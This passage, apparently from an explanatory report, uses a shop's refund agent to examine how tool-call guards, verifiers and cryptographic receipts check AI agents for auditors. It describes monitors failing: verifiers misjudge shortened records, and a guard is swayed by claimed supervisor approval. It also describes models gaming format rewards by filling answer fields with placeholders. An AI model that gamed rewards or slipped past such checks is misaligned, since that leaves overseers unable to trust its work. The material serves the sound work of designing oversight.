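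Haiku's loss, however, came from the limit of 2,048 tokens per response, which 49% of its JSON responses hit. Most of those responses were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini is a better example of competition, because its score fell from 62.3% to 34.3% even though none of its responses reached the limit, and raising the limit barely helped.

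The evidence that strong models are immune is also shaky. Sonnet scored 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the long-schema test, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service that runs the model, but an outside user can't verify that.

Schema length mattered a lot. Haiku scored 90.3% with a short schema that had one reasoning field and 55.3% with the long one. Lee and colleagues, who also used a short schema, found no loss for Haiku on math. The shop's refund schema is short too, but it has no reasoning field.

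### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A schema that leaves no room for reasoning can reduce accuracy more than a long schema does. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of Fan's problems in free text, 17.0% when the schema allowed only an answer, and 58.7% when the schema also had a field for reasoning. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when the software forced it to reply with only a function call. If the shop's software forces the agent to open its reply with `issue_refund`, the agent has to choose an order number and an amount without first reasoning in writing.

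The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and produce the structured output afterwards. There are several ways to do this:

- **Two passes.** The model answers in free text, and a second request turns the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests this significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations and worsened 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The model works through the problem in a separate scratchpad before it writes the output. This improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11.
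- **One prompt with two phases.** Fan told models to think first and format second within one response. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.
- **A trigger.** Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose letting the model write freely until it produces certain tokens, which switch the constraint on.

Ray recommends the same approach under the motto "reason free, constrain late". In a small comparison of four models, this approach always produced valid output, and 40.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 26.8% for a schema that allowed only an answer. The second step, converting the answer to the required format, can introduce errors. Tam and colleagues occasionally saw this when Llama 3 8B converted its answers. A refund agent could similarly miscopy the order number during conversion.

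The remedy moves the reasoning out of the structured output and into the transcript, which the auditor may not be able to read. The auditor may see more correct refunds, but cannot tell from the call whether the agent reasoned first or guessed.

### Rewarding the format during training

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model a format, by rewarding outputs that follow it. A simple version gives 0.2 points if the output matches the template and 0.8 if the answer is correct. The format reward is popular because a program can compute it instantly, without access to the right answer.

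Many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that get above-average rewards. Suppose the refund agent makes eight attempts at a difficult case and gets the order number wrong every time, but three of the calls are valid. Those three get a reward of 0.2 each and the other five get nothing, so the average is 0.075. Training makes the three valid calls more likely, including their wrong order numbers, so the model can learn only the format from this reward on a task it can't yet solve.

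Once every attempt has a valid format, each earns the same 0.2 points, so the format reward no longer affects the comparison and only correct answers score higher. The risk is therefore greatest when the developer has no reliable way to score correctness. A program can easily check that the note is under 200 characters, but it is much harder to judge whether the note describes the damage truthfully. The email that read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." would have earned the full format reward.

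Lee and colleagues found that enforcing an XML format on GPT-5.4 nano lowered its accuracy on competition math by 59 points. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints," as if it had learned the form of an answer without the substance. On one prompt, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. The researchers suspect that the newer model's training on structured output focused on JSON and didn't carry over to other formats. They couldn't see how OpenAI trained the model, so they don't know whether a format reward contributed.

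To isolate the effect of a format reward, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and score both on correctness. The scoring rule matters because a model can appear to reason better when it has only learned where to put its answer. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's answers to math problems using three different rules for finding the final number in the text, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. If a scoring rule misses many correct answers, a model could gain a large part of that difference by learning the expected template, without solving any more problems.

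## Which rules can be checked from the tool call alone?

The shop's refund policy contains rules that the schema doesn't express. For example, a refund may not exceed the price of the order, and the agent must look up the order before refunding anything. Whether the auditor can check a rule depends on where the shop keeps the fact that decides it.

| Rule | What the rule is about | What a checker needs |
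|---|---|---|
| The refund is at most 50,000 cents | Arguments | The call |
| The refund is no more than the order's price | Arguments and current data | The call and the order record |
| The agent looked up the order first | Order of actions | The list of earlier calls |
| The customer confirmed the refund | Conversation | The conversation, or a reliable record of the confirmation |

Only the first rule can be checked from the call alone. Checking the second also requires one number from the shop's database. Checking the third requires the earlier calls, including their arguments, because an agent could look up one order, A-20417, and then refund a different one, A-20471.

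Agents break all of these kinds of rules. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that compares every proposed tool call with a formal policy before the call runs. Five small Qwen models did simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and the program stopped 1,702 calls, some for more than one reason. Of these, 551 were invalid in form, mostly because the agent tried to use tools that belonged to the customer's own device. Authority was lacking in 572, including 338 changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. An earlier step was missing in 411, and the policy ruled out the action altogether in 313. A format check with a list of the tools the agent may use would have caught at most about a third of the stopped calls. The proportions could differ for stronger agents.

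### How guards decide

A guard is a program that runs just before a tool call and either lets it through or blocks it. ToolGuard, which IBM researchers describe in Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, produces guards from a company's written policy:

1. A language model reads the policy and assigns each rule to the tools it concerns.
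2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it.
3. A language model turns the examples into tests and writes a Python function for each tool. It revises the function until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the function for that tool runs first. If it finds a violation, the agent has to revise its plan.

A guard for the refund could contain these lines:

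```python
def guard_issue_refund(call, shop):
    if call.amount_cents > 50000:
        block("The refund exceeds the limit.")
    order = shop.get_order(call.order_id)
    if call.amount_cents > order.price_cents:
        block("The refund exceeds the price of the order.")
```

A guard function always gives the same answer to the same inputs, and an auditor can read its code. The weak point is translating the policy into code. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand, and the best model's guards passed 82% of them on average when people had assigned the rules to the tools, but 75% when a model had assigned them. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may translate better.

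Other checkers use a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical formulas true. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes one called Solver-Aided, which translates the policy into formulas for the solver Z3. A checker of this kind can insert the values from a call and use the solver to search for a way the rule could still be broken. If the solver finds none, the call complies.

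Suppose the shop's rule is that total refunds for an order may not exceed its price, and the customer paid 18,450 cents. If the checker has the price but no record of earlier refunds, the solver will show that an earlier refund of even one cent would break the rule. The call and the price therefore aren't enough to decide whether the new refund is allowed, and the solver can't determine whether the shop made such an earlier refund.

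Solvers can handle rules about the order of actions in the same way. *MANTRA* (2026), which uses Z3 to validate test cases for agents, gives the example of an agent that must check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker. The rule becomes a constraint on numbered steps. For the refund, if step *i* is `issue_refund`, then some earlier step *j* must be `lookup_order` for the same order. The solver needs the list of steps to test this. *Soteria* (2026) presents a system that examines the agent's plan before any of it runs. It rejects the plan if a call could violate its tool's requirements or if any possible run could violate the policy. An auditor relying on that result would need evidence of which plan the system examined and whether the agent followed it.

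Checking even a simple refund rule often requires information that isn't in the tool call. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a policy on refund methods into a checking function with three inputs: the order number, the original payment source and the refund destination. The function runs before a call to `cancel_order`, which contains only the order number and the destination, so the payment source has to come from elsewhere.

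This makes it hard to say which guards use only the arguments. Kang and colleagues put ToolGuard and Solver-Aided in that category, but they estimate that ToolGuard's guards make 7 to 10 database lookups of their own in a typical simulated task that requires a change. *PolicyGuide* (2026) states that both systems can also use the conversation history. The version relevant to the results below is the one Kang and colleagues tested, in which ToolGuard's guards could query the database but did not receive the conversation. They had no direct way to check that the customer had explicitly confirmed a cancellation, which ToolGuard's own example policy requires.

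### Identical calls after different conversations

Suppose 100 conversations end in refund calls that are identical except for the order number. The policy permits the refund in 60 of them, where the customer confirmed it, and forbids it in the other 40, where the customer asked for a replacement lid.

A rule that is given only the call gets the same input every time, so it must either permit the call every time, which is wrong in 40 cases, or block it every time, which is wrong in 60. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that permits the call with probability *q* makes 40*q* + 60(1 − *q*) = 60 − 20*q* errors on average, which is lowest when *q* is 1. The best such rule therefore permits every refund and errs 40% of the time. A checker that reads and understands the conversations could get all 100 right.

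If a share *p* of the histories behind a call permit it, the lowest possible error rate for a check that sees only the call is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A check can have a low error rate and still be useless. If 99 of 100 customers confirmed their refunds, a check that permits every refund is wrong only 1% of the time, but it catches none of the unconfirmed ones.

The best rule also depends on how much harm each error does. If an unauthorized refund does three times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one, permitting all 100 calls does 40 × 3 = 120 units of harm, while blocking them all does 60. The shop should then block all 100 refunds, even though 60 of them are authorized.

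Kang and colleagues prove a related result in an appendix. They write *H* for the history, *A* for the call, and *p*(*H*, *A*) for the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. Their guard doesn't answer yes or no. It sees only *A* and gives a score *g*(*A*) between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the squared difference between the score and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if not). The lowest average penalty that any such guard can achieve is

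E[*p*(*H*, *A*)(1 − *p*(*H*, *A*))] + E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the extra uncertainty from not seeing the history, and it is zero only if compliance is equally likely under every history that could have led to a given call.

In the refund example, the conversation determines the correct answer, so *p* is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in 40%. The first term is therefore zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which the guard achieves by always giving the score 0.6. This is an average squared error, so it doesn't contradict the 40% figure, which counts wrong decisions. According to the appendix, a guard making yes-or-no decisions must err on at least one of two histories that lead to the same call but require different answers. How often it errs depends on how common each history is.

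The same reasoning applies to a guard that sees more than the call. If it also sees the order record, it still can't distinguish two conversations when the call and the record are the same in both. A larger model or a better solver doesn't help because the information isn't in the input. A `customer_confirmed` field in the call doesn't help either if the agent writes `true` after both conversations.

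The shop could instead record the confirmation outside the conversation. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the customer confirms on a trusted screen that the agent doesn't control. Each approval covers one exact action and can be used only once. The guard checks for this approval instead of interpreting what the customer wrote. If the shop's customers confirmed by pressing a button marked "Refund 184.50 euros", an auditor who trusted the record of that press could check the confirmation without reading the conversation. Some rules can't be checked this way. The airline policy that Kang and colleagues used forbids agents to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it, and only the conversation shows who raised the subject.

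Sankar and colleagues' system also depends on how much of the written policy its formal rules cover. Without the system, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. But a language model that judged the same runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of the runs with the system, compared with 9.7% without it. These percentages are approximate because the judge was fallible.

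### PolicyGuard and the missing conversation

Kang and colleagues split the airline policy from τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service, into 43 requirements. A guard could check 14 of them from the tool call's arguments alone. The other 29, about two thirds, depended on the conversation or on the result of an earlier lookup.

Of those 29 requirements, 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, according to the researchers' own labels. The other 10 need only a lookup, such as whether a credit card is in the customer's profile. A guard with access to the database could therefore in principle check 24 of the 43 requirements, or 56%. The 10 lookup rules are also much easier for an auditor to check, because the shop can supply an order record without disclosing the conversation. The labels involve some judgment, and reclassifying the three most debatable requirements would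 reduce the 29 to 26.

PolicyGuard is a second language model placed between the agent and its tools. Whenever the agent tries to change something, PolicyGuard reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with advice on what to do next, such as asking the customer for confirmation. Calls that only read data skip this check.

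The researchers tested PolicyGuard with three agents on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. In 24 of these the agent should refuse the customer's request, and in 26 it should make a change. Each agent attempted each task four times and got credit for the task only if all four attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Guard | All tasks | Refusal tasks | Change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 46% | 75% | 19% |
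| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 52% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 58% | 100% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 72% | 96% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 58% | 100% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 78% | 100% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 48% | 75% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 44% | 79% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 60% | 100% | 23% |

ToolGuard helped GPT 5.4 and hurt the other two agents. It improved refusals for all three but blocked 71% to 79% of their attempted changes, many of which were legitimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had little to gain because it was already good at refusing, and it lost most of its successful changes. Even GPT 5.4 gained only in consistency, and its success rate on single attempts fell from 64.0% to 57.5%. PolicyGuard's developers ran this comparison, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

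PolicyGuard's gain also came mainly from refusals. Across the three agents combined, its effect on the change tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT 5.4 completed only one more task with PolicyGuard than without it in each of the benchmark's shop and phone company sets, which have 114 tasks each.

To find out how much the conversation contributes, the researchers removed the messages between the customer and the agent. They used GPT 5.4 and a version of the verifier that had the policy but no checklist. This "blind" verifier still saw every tool call and result.

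| What the verifier saw | Correct refusals | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, tool calls and results | 95.8% | 26.0% |
| Tool calls and results | 99.0% | 0 of 104 simulations |

When the verifier didn't have the conversation, none of the 104 simulations that required a change succeeded, but results on the refusal tasks improved slightly. A verifier that requires evidence of the customer's confirmation can't find it without the conversation, so it blocks the call, which is the right answer on every refusal task. A program that blocked every change without reading anything could also score close to 100% on refusals. It could succeed on up to 24 of the 50 tasks, or 48%, which is more than the 46% GPT 5.4 scored with no guard.

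When an operator reports how many forbidden actions a guard stops, an auditor should also ask for the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks. Sankar and colleagues give both figures for a test in which attackers tried to manipulate the agents. Their guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the agents in that test had no permission to change anything.

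The blind verifier's result comes from one model, and the verifier completed only 26% of the changes even with the conversation, so it doesn't show that every blind verifier would block everything. One that approved changes when unsure would let through both legitimate and forbidden ones.

Verifiers that can read the conversation also make mistakes. PolicyGuard once blocked a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes". It also accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered the price difference, leaving the booking system to reject the payment. When simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request, the share of refusal tasks with four correct attempts fell from 100% to 87.5%.

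The verifier also needs the text that the shop wants to keep from the auditor. The shop can run the verifier internally, perhaps inside protected hardware that proves which program ran, but the auditor then receives only a verdict, without the evidence.

### What verifiers do with a shortened record

An operator might share more than the single call but less than the full transcript, such as a record with the details removed. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested whether language models still judge an agent's run correctly from such a record. Seven models judged about 2,200 test cases from four benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, the questions included whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe and which of two runs was better.

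Each model judged the original record first and then three shortened versions. In one, a single entry replaced several tool calls and their results. In another, part of the work appeared as a task given to another agent, and the verifier saw only the result that agent returned. In the third, a marker replaced the earlier history while the most recent steps stayed visible. The run was the same in all four records, so any change in the verdict came from the verifier or what it could see.

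The researchers counted only the judgments that were right on the original record, and measured how many of them failed on the shortened ones:

| Shortened version | Failed | Wrong verdict | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps merged | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |
| Work delegated out of view | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% |
| History compacted | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% |

A wrong verdict is worse than a missing one because it looks the same as a correct verdict. When the verdict is missing, the auditor knows there isn't enough evidence and can ask for more.

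Which failure occurs depends heavily on the instructions, which followed four protocols. The first asked models for a verdict directly. The second had them decide first whether the visible evidence was sufficient, and allowed them to abstain. The third let them request the hidden part. The fourth had the model audit the answer from the second, without any new evidence. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are for records with merged steps. The last column shows the share of bad runs that a model had correctly rejected and then approved from a shortened record, across all three versions and the two benchmarks where this comparison makes sense.

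| Protocol | Wrong verdict | No usable verdict | Bad runs newly approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 15.8% | 0.7% | 41.3% |
| Evidence check | 10.6% | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| May request the hidden part | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Evidence check and audit | 9.4% | 39.9% | 24.8% |

Direct verdicts had the lowest total failure rate, but almost all of their failures were wrong verdicts, and they approved the most bad runs. The extra audit mostly added abstentions. On the shortened records, reconsidering the same incomplete evidence did more harm than good, repairing 8.7% of wrong or missing answers but spoiling 28.5% of correct ones.

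These verifiers often approved bad runs when evidence was missing, whereas PolicyGuard's blind verifier blocked everything. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. PolicyGuard's verifier has to find evidence that the agent met each requirement. Sheshanarayana and Goli told their verifiers not to assume anything about omitted steps, so a run could look fine if its only bad step was omitted. An auditor given a verdict on a partial record needs to know how the verifier treats missing evidence.

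Restoring the missing evidence recovered 85.5% of the failed judgments and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, the researchers compared this with weaker remedies. Asking the verifier again with the same shortened record recovered 23% to 33% of the failures, so some failures came from unstable verifiers rather than missing evidence. Restoring only the names and order of the actions, without arguments or results, recovered 34% to 54%. Restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. For the refund, a list showing that `lookup_order` came before `issue_refund` would therefore help a verifier somewhat, even with every value removed.

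The verifiers were also weak even with the full record. On the largest benchmark, which asks whether a run was safe, most combinations of model and protocol scored between 51% and 66%, and guessing would score 50%, so some of the judgments that "failed" may have been correct only by chance the first time.

This study shortened the records rather than hiding parts of them cryptographically. The researchers held the originals and could restore the missing parts exactly. An auditor who receives a shortened record from the shop has no such assurance, because the shop could have altered the record before shortening it or could later fabricate a "missing" part.

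## How can an operator show some fields and prove that they belong to the full record?

When the auditor asks for more of a shortened record, cryptography can stop the shop from making up the missing part. The shop sends the auditor a commitment to the whole record in advance, and every part it reveals later has to match that commitment.

### Hiding an amount behind a hash

The simplest commitment is a hash of the amount. The shop hashes 18450 and sends the result. If it later claims that the amount was 1845, the hash of the new figure won't match. But the auditor can also find the amount by hashing every number from 0 to 50,000 until one matches. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, so the hash doesn't keep the amount private. xkumakichi (2026) warns in *XAIP Receipts*, a proposed format for recording agent actions, that hashing inputs doesn't make guessable values private.

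The remedy is a salt, a random value that the shop hashes together with the amount and keeps secret until it reveals the amount. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) recommends at least 128 random bits. With 128 bits, the auditor would have to try up to 2^128 salts (about 3.4 × 10^38) for each possible amount. To open the commitment, the shop sends the amount and the salt, and the auditor repeats the hash.

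Each field needs its own salt. If the shop used the same one for the amount and the reason code, revealing the amount would give away the salt, and the auditor could find the reason code in six guesses.

A good commitment is hiding, which means that nobody can work out the value from it, and binding, which means that the shop can't open it to a different value. Binding is harder to achieve against the shop because it creates the records. Someone who receives a finished commitment has to find a second input that matches a given hash. The shop can choose both inputs, so it only needs to find any two combinations of amount and salt that share a hash, and it can later reveal whichever suits it. With the common hash function SHA-256, finding two such combinations takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. If the shop kept only the first 32 bits of each hash, about 80,000 attempts would be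 enough.

### Eight fields under one hash

A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one hash. Suppose the shop's record of the refund has eight fields: the five arguments of the call, the customer's number, the time and the name of the tool. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, specifies a tree that works like this:

1. The shop gives each field a fresh salt and writes the field's name, salt and value as a small JSON object.
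2. It hashes each object and sorts the eight hashes, called leaves, by field name.
3. It hashes neighboring leaves in pairs, which gives four hashes, then pairs those to get two, and then one. The last hash is the root.

```
amount_cents ──┐
               ├─ A ──┐
currency ──────┘      │
                      ├─ E ──┐
customer_id ───┐      │      │
               ├─ B ──┘      │
note ──────────┘             │
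                             ├─ root
order_id ──────┐             │
               ├─ C ──┐      │
reason_code ───┘      │      │
                      ├─ F ──┘
time ──────────┐      │
               ├─ D ──┘
tool_name ─────┘
```

The shop signs the root and sends it to the auditor. To show the amount later, it sends the amount, its salt, its position in the tree and three hashes: the currency leaf, B and F. The auditor hashes the amount's object to get its leaf, then combines that leaf with the currency leaf to get A, A with B to get E, and E with F to get the root. If this root equals the signed one, the amount was in the record. The three 32-byte hashes take up 96 bytes, and the secret salts keep them from revealing the other fields.

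Doubling the number of leaves adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one record in a tree of 1,024 needs ten hashes (320 bytes), and a proof in a tree of a million needs 20. The shop could build a second tree over each day's 3,000 refunds and send the auditor a single root every evening. Proving that one refund belongs to that day would take at most 12 hashes.

The leaf includes the field's name so that the shop can't pass off another number in the record, such as the item's price, as the refund amount. Leaves and inner hashes also start with different prefix bytes, so the shop can't present an inner hash as a field.

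A successful check shows that the amount was in the record the shop committed to and hasn't changed since. The amount could still have been false when the shop wrote it down, and the seven hidden fields could still contain something harmful.

### Why a chain needs an outside copy

A tree suits a finished batch of records. When records arrive one at a time, the shop can instead use a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. The hash of the newest record, called the head, depends on all the earlier records. If someone changes a refund on Monday's list from 75,000 cents to 18,450, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the next record.

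The shop can repair the chain because it holds the signing key. It recomputes every later hash and signs the records again, which takes seconds for a few thousand records, and the new chain passes every check. Sahu (2026) acknowledges in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that the proposed format can't detect this.

The auditor can detect the edit only if they already have a head from before the change. Suppose the shop sends the head on Monday evening and alters the record on Thursday. The auditor recomputes the chain up to Monday evening and gets a different head. But if the shop sends its first head on Friday, the altered chain will match it. If the shop sends a head every evening, it can still rewrite the current day's records unnoticed, but not those of earlier days.

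A published head works as well as one sent to the auditor, provided the shop can't replace it. Farley makes the same point about signed statements of a chain's length, without which an auditor can't tell that the newest records are missing. If the shop stores such a statement next to the records, it can delete both.

### Receipts for agent actions

A receipt is a signed record of one agent action. In Farley's design, software between the agent and its tools decides whether a call may go ahead and signs a receipt for the decision. A receipt for the refund might look like this, with the long values shortened:

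```json
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "protectmcp:decision",
    "tool_name": "issue_refund",
    "decision": "allow",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:4be1...",
    "committed_fields_root": "93c0...",
    "previousReceiptHash": "sha256:d27a...",
    "issued_at": "2026-10-05T09:14:22Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7Hq2..."
  },
  "signature": { "alg": "EdDSA", "kid": "sb:issuer:7Hq2...", "sig": "a60f..." }
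}
```

The decision can also be `deny`, `rate_limit` or `require_approval`. Two fields are optional: `previousReceiptHash`, which links the receipts into a chain, and `committed_fields_root`, which is the root of a Merkle tree like the one above. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in a receipt, so a basic receipt doesn't contain the amount. The shop could define its own type of receipt that commits to each argument with a random salt of at least 16 bytes, and then disclose the arguments individually.

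Two programs can write the same JSON object with different field order or spacing, which changes the hash. Farley therefore has the signer and the verifier first put the payload into a canonical form, with sorted fields and no spaces between them. Sahu's chain avoids this step by hashing each receipt exactly as the signer transmitted it.

The policy digest identifies the rules behind the decision. The shop hashes each policy file, lists the file names and hashes in a fixed order, and hashes the list. If the shop publishes the files, the auditor can recompute the digest and read the policy the shop says it applied. If the files stay secret, the auditor can only tell whether two receipts name the same policy. A matching digest doesn't prove that any software applied the policy to this refund.

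The auditor also has to get the shop's public key from somewhere other than the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could sign a fake receipt and include the matching public key.

An `allow` receipt records only permission to make the refund. The payment may have failed, or the agent may never have sent the call. Farley puts the outcome in a second receipt, which the software issues after the tool returns its result.

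A receipt can list evidence for a decision, such as the customer's consent, marked "satisfied". Farley treats this entry as the shop's own claim unless a party outside the shop's control has signed it and the auditor has independently obtained the key to check the signature. The signature covers only the kind of evidence, its state, a reference and an optional date. It doesn't cover the refund decision, so the shop could attach the same signed consent to many receipts, and the auditor has to check that the reference belongs to this order.

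One optional field undermines the privacy of the design. It holds the length of associated data such as the tool's input, an unsalted hash of that data and, if the operator wishes, its first 256 characters. The refund call is about 120 characters long, so this preview would reveal all of it, despite the ban on tool arguments. Without the preview, an auditor who knew the order number could still work out the details of a refund that had no note by hashing the 900,018 combinations of amount, currency and reason until one matched.

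### Competing drafts

Farley's proposal is an individual Internet-Draft. This means that Farley submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes many internet protocols, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The IETF's page for the June version lists no publication stream and gives the status as "I-D Exists", and the August version is marked as an independent submission. Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them.

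*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts an IETF design for public logs, and *Vaara Receipt* (2026) ties each decision to the evidence behind it. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the limits of the agent's authority before the agent starts. The Proof-of-Behavior draft also combines signed receipts with a hash chain. Sahu cites seven drafts for linked records of agent actions, including Farley's and Toraman's.

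| Draft | Version | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | August 29, 2026 | March 2, 2027 |
| Sahu | August 2026 | February 17, 2027 |
| Toraman | August 15, 2026 | February 16, 2027 |
| *Vaara Receipt* | June 2026 | December 25, 2026 |
| xkumakichi | June 2026 | December 21, 2026 |
| Nelson | June 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 |

The formats aren't interchangeable. For example, Farley's format and Sahu's format differ in which bytes are signed and how the chains are linked, so a verifier for one will reject receipts in the other.

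Farley's draft lists 11 implementations, but eight come from Farley's own organization, ScopeBlind, or its Veritas Acta project. The other three don't issue receipts: a Microsoft toolkit reads them, an Amazon project evaluates policies, and the public log Rekor can store them. The specification is still changing. Its August version resolved a contradiction about which bytes the signature covers, which a reviewer had found by building an independent verifier. An operator that adopts any of these formats now may have to replace it later, although the underlying hashes and signatures are well established.

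### The parts that the IETF has standardized

SD-JWT, the token format that Fett and colleagues describe, has been a Proposed Standard since November 2025, which means it has been through public review and represents the consensus of the IETF community. Like Farley's format, it hashes each hideable field with its name and a salt, but it puts all the hashes in a signed list instead of a tree. Before encoding, the list takes 256 bytes for eight fields and about 32 kilobytes for 1,024. Farley recommends SD-JWT to anyone who wants to disclose individual fields of such a token and doesn't need a tree. An operator proving fields from a single refund would fit that description.

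SD-JWT separates the issuer, who signs the data, from the holder, who decides what to show. For example, a government might issue a digital identity card, and the citizen might show only the date of birth on it. If the shop is both issuer and holder, the signature proves only that the shop vouches for its own record. It would be better for the payment company to issue a token for each payout and for the shop to disclose the amount from it. The payment company would then be vouching for the amount, and the shop could still withhold the customer's name from the auditor.

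Anyone who forwards an SD-JWT can remove disclosed fields without invalidating the issuer's signature. If the shop discloses the amount and the note through a consultant, the consultant can remove the note. An optional second signature by the holder prevents this because it covers the exact set of disclosed fields and the intended recipient.

For publishing heads and roots, the relevant standard is SCITT, which stands for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a service that keeps an append-only log of signed statements. The shop would submit its signed root each evening. The service would check the submission against its registration rules, add it to the log and return a signed proof of inclusion. (SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but it certifies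 that a statement is in the log, whereas an agent's receipt records an action.)

A log also protects against an operator that keeps two histories. The shop could show the auditor one chain and the payment company another, and each chain would pass its own checks. If both recipients look up the same entry in the log, they will notice the difference. They have to trust that everyone sees the same entries in the log, but auditors with access to it can check its consistency.

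The log doesn't need to contain the refunds, because the shop can register only the root. SCITT also permits encrypted statements. As Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, the log can't stop a dishonest issuer from submitting a false statement, but it preserves the statement, so the issuer can't quietly withdraw it later. Their examples all come from the software supply chain, and the specifications that would apply SCITT to agents, such as Toraman's, are still drafts.

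### Misleading selections and leaks

The operator can mislead the auditor without altering any field. Suppose the hidden note reads "Customer wanted a new lid, refunded to close the case." If the shop discloses only the amount, the currency and the reason code `damaged_item`, all three proofs pass and the refund looks ordinary. The shop could also choose 20 unremarkable refunds out of 3,000 and prove every field in them.

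The auditor can limit this by receiving the root before choosing which records and fields to open. The two sides should also agree on a list of fields that every record must contain, because otherwise the shop can leave out an awkward field and commit to the rest. With that list, an auditor who asks for the note and gets no valid proof knows that something is wrong.

Partial disclosure of evidence can mislead in the same way. If the shop showed that consent was "satisfied" but hid who said so, the auditor might mistake the shop's own claim for independent confirmation. Farley therefore requires operators to disclose an evidence entry in full or not at all.

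Disclosed fields can also reveal hidden ones. If the shop shows the order number and the auditor has the price list, the auditor can work out the amount of a full refund. Fett and colleagues exclude protection against such inferences from their format's guarantees.

The structure of a proof can also reveal information. In Farley's tree, each proof includes the number of leaves. A refund without the optional note has seven fields instead of eight, so an auditor who never asks to see the note can still tell whether the agent wrote one. The shop could avoid this by always including the field, even when empty. SD-JWT allows issuers to add decoy hashes that don't correspond to any field, and it requires them to hide the original order of the fields.

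Two recipients who see different fields of the same record can combine what they learn. If the shop shows the amount to the auditor and the customer number to a delivery company, both receive the same signed root, so they can match the two disclosures and find out how much that customer got back. Fett and colleagues warn that recipients can match disclosures this way under every method based on salted hashes, even when the holder discloses no fields. The shop can prevent this by giving each recipient a separate copy of the record with new salts and a new signature, as long as the visible times don't identify the refund. But it then has to convince each recipient that the copies agree.

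The fields outside the tree stay visible to everyone who gets the receipt. Farley considers the tool's name and the decision non-sensitive, which is reasonable for `issue_refund` but wouldn't be for a clinic's tool named `book_chemotherapy`. The number and times of the receipts also show how busy the shop is, and a competitor could infer from a sudden rise in refunds that a product is faulty. Publishing one root a day reveals much less than publishing a receipt for each refund.

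### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require operators to use any of these methods. According to Sahu, the Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, but it doesn't prescribe a common record format with protection against tampering. A company could therefore keep an ordinary log of every required event and later edit it without being detected.

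Sahu also claims that a format only its author can check wouldn't satisfy the Act, but cites no specific provision. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) matches receipt fields to Articles 12 and 26. It is another individual proposal, so following it doesn't guarantee a regulator's acceptance. The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system anyway, in which case the auditor would have to ask for commitments and published roots in the contract.

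## How can a field be checked without being shown?

Disclosing a field proves that it belongs to the record, but it also shows the auditor the value. To keep the refund amount private, the shop can leave the field undisclosed and prove a predicate about it, a yes-or-no statement such as "the amount is at most 50,000 cents". A zero-knowledge proof proves to the auditor that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about the amount.

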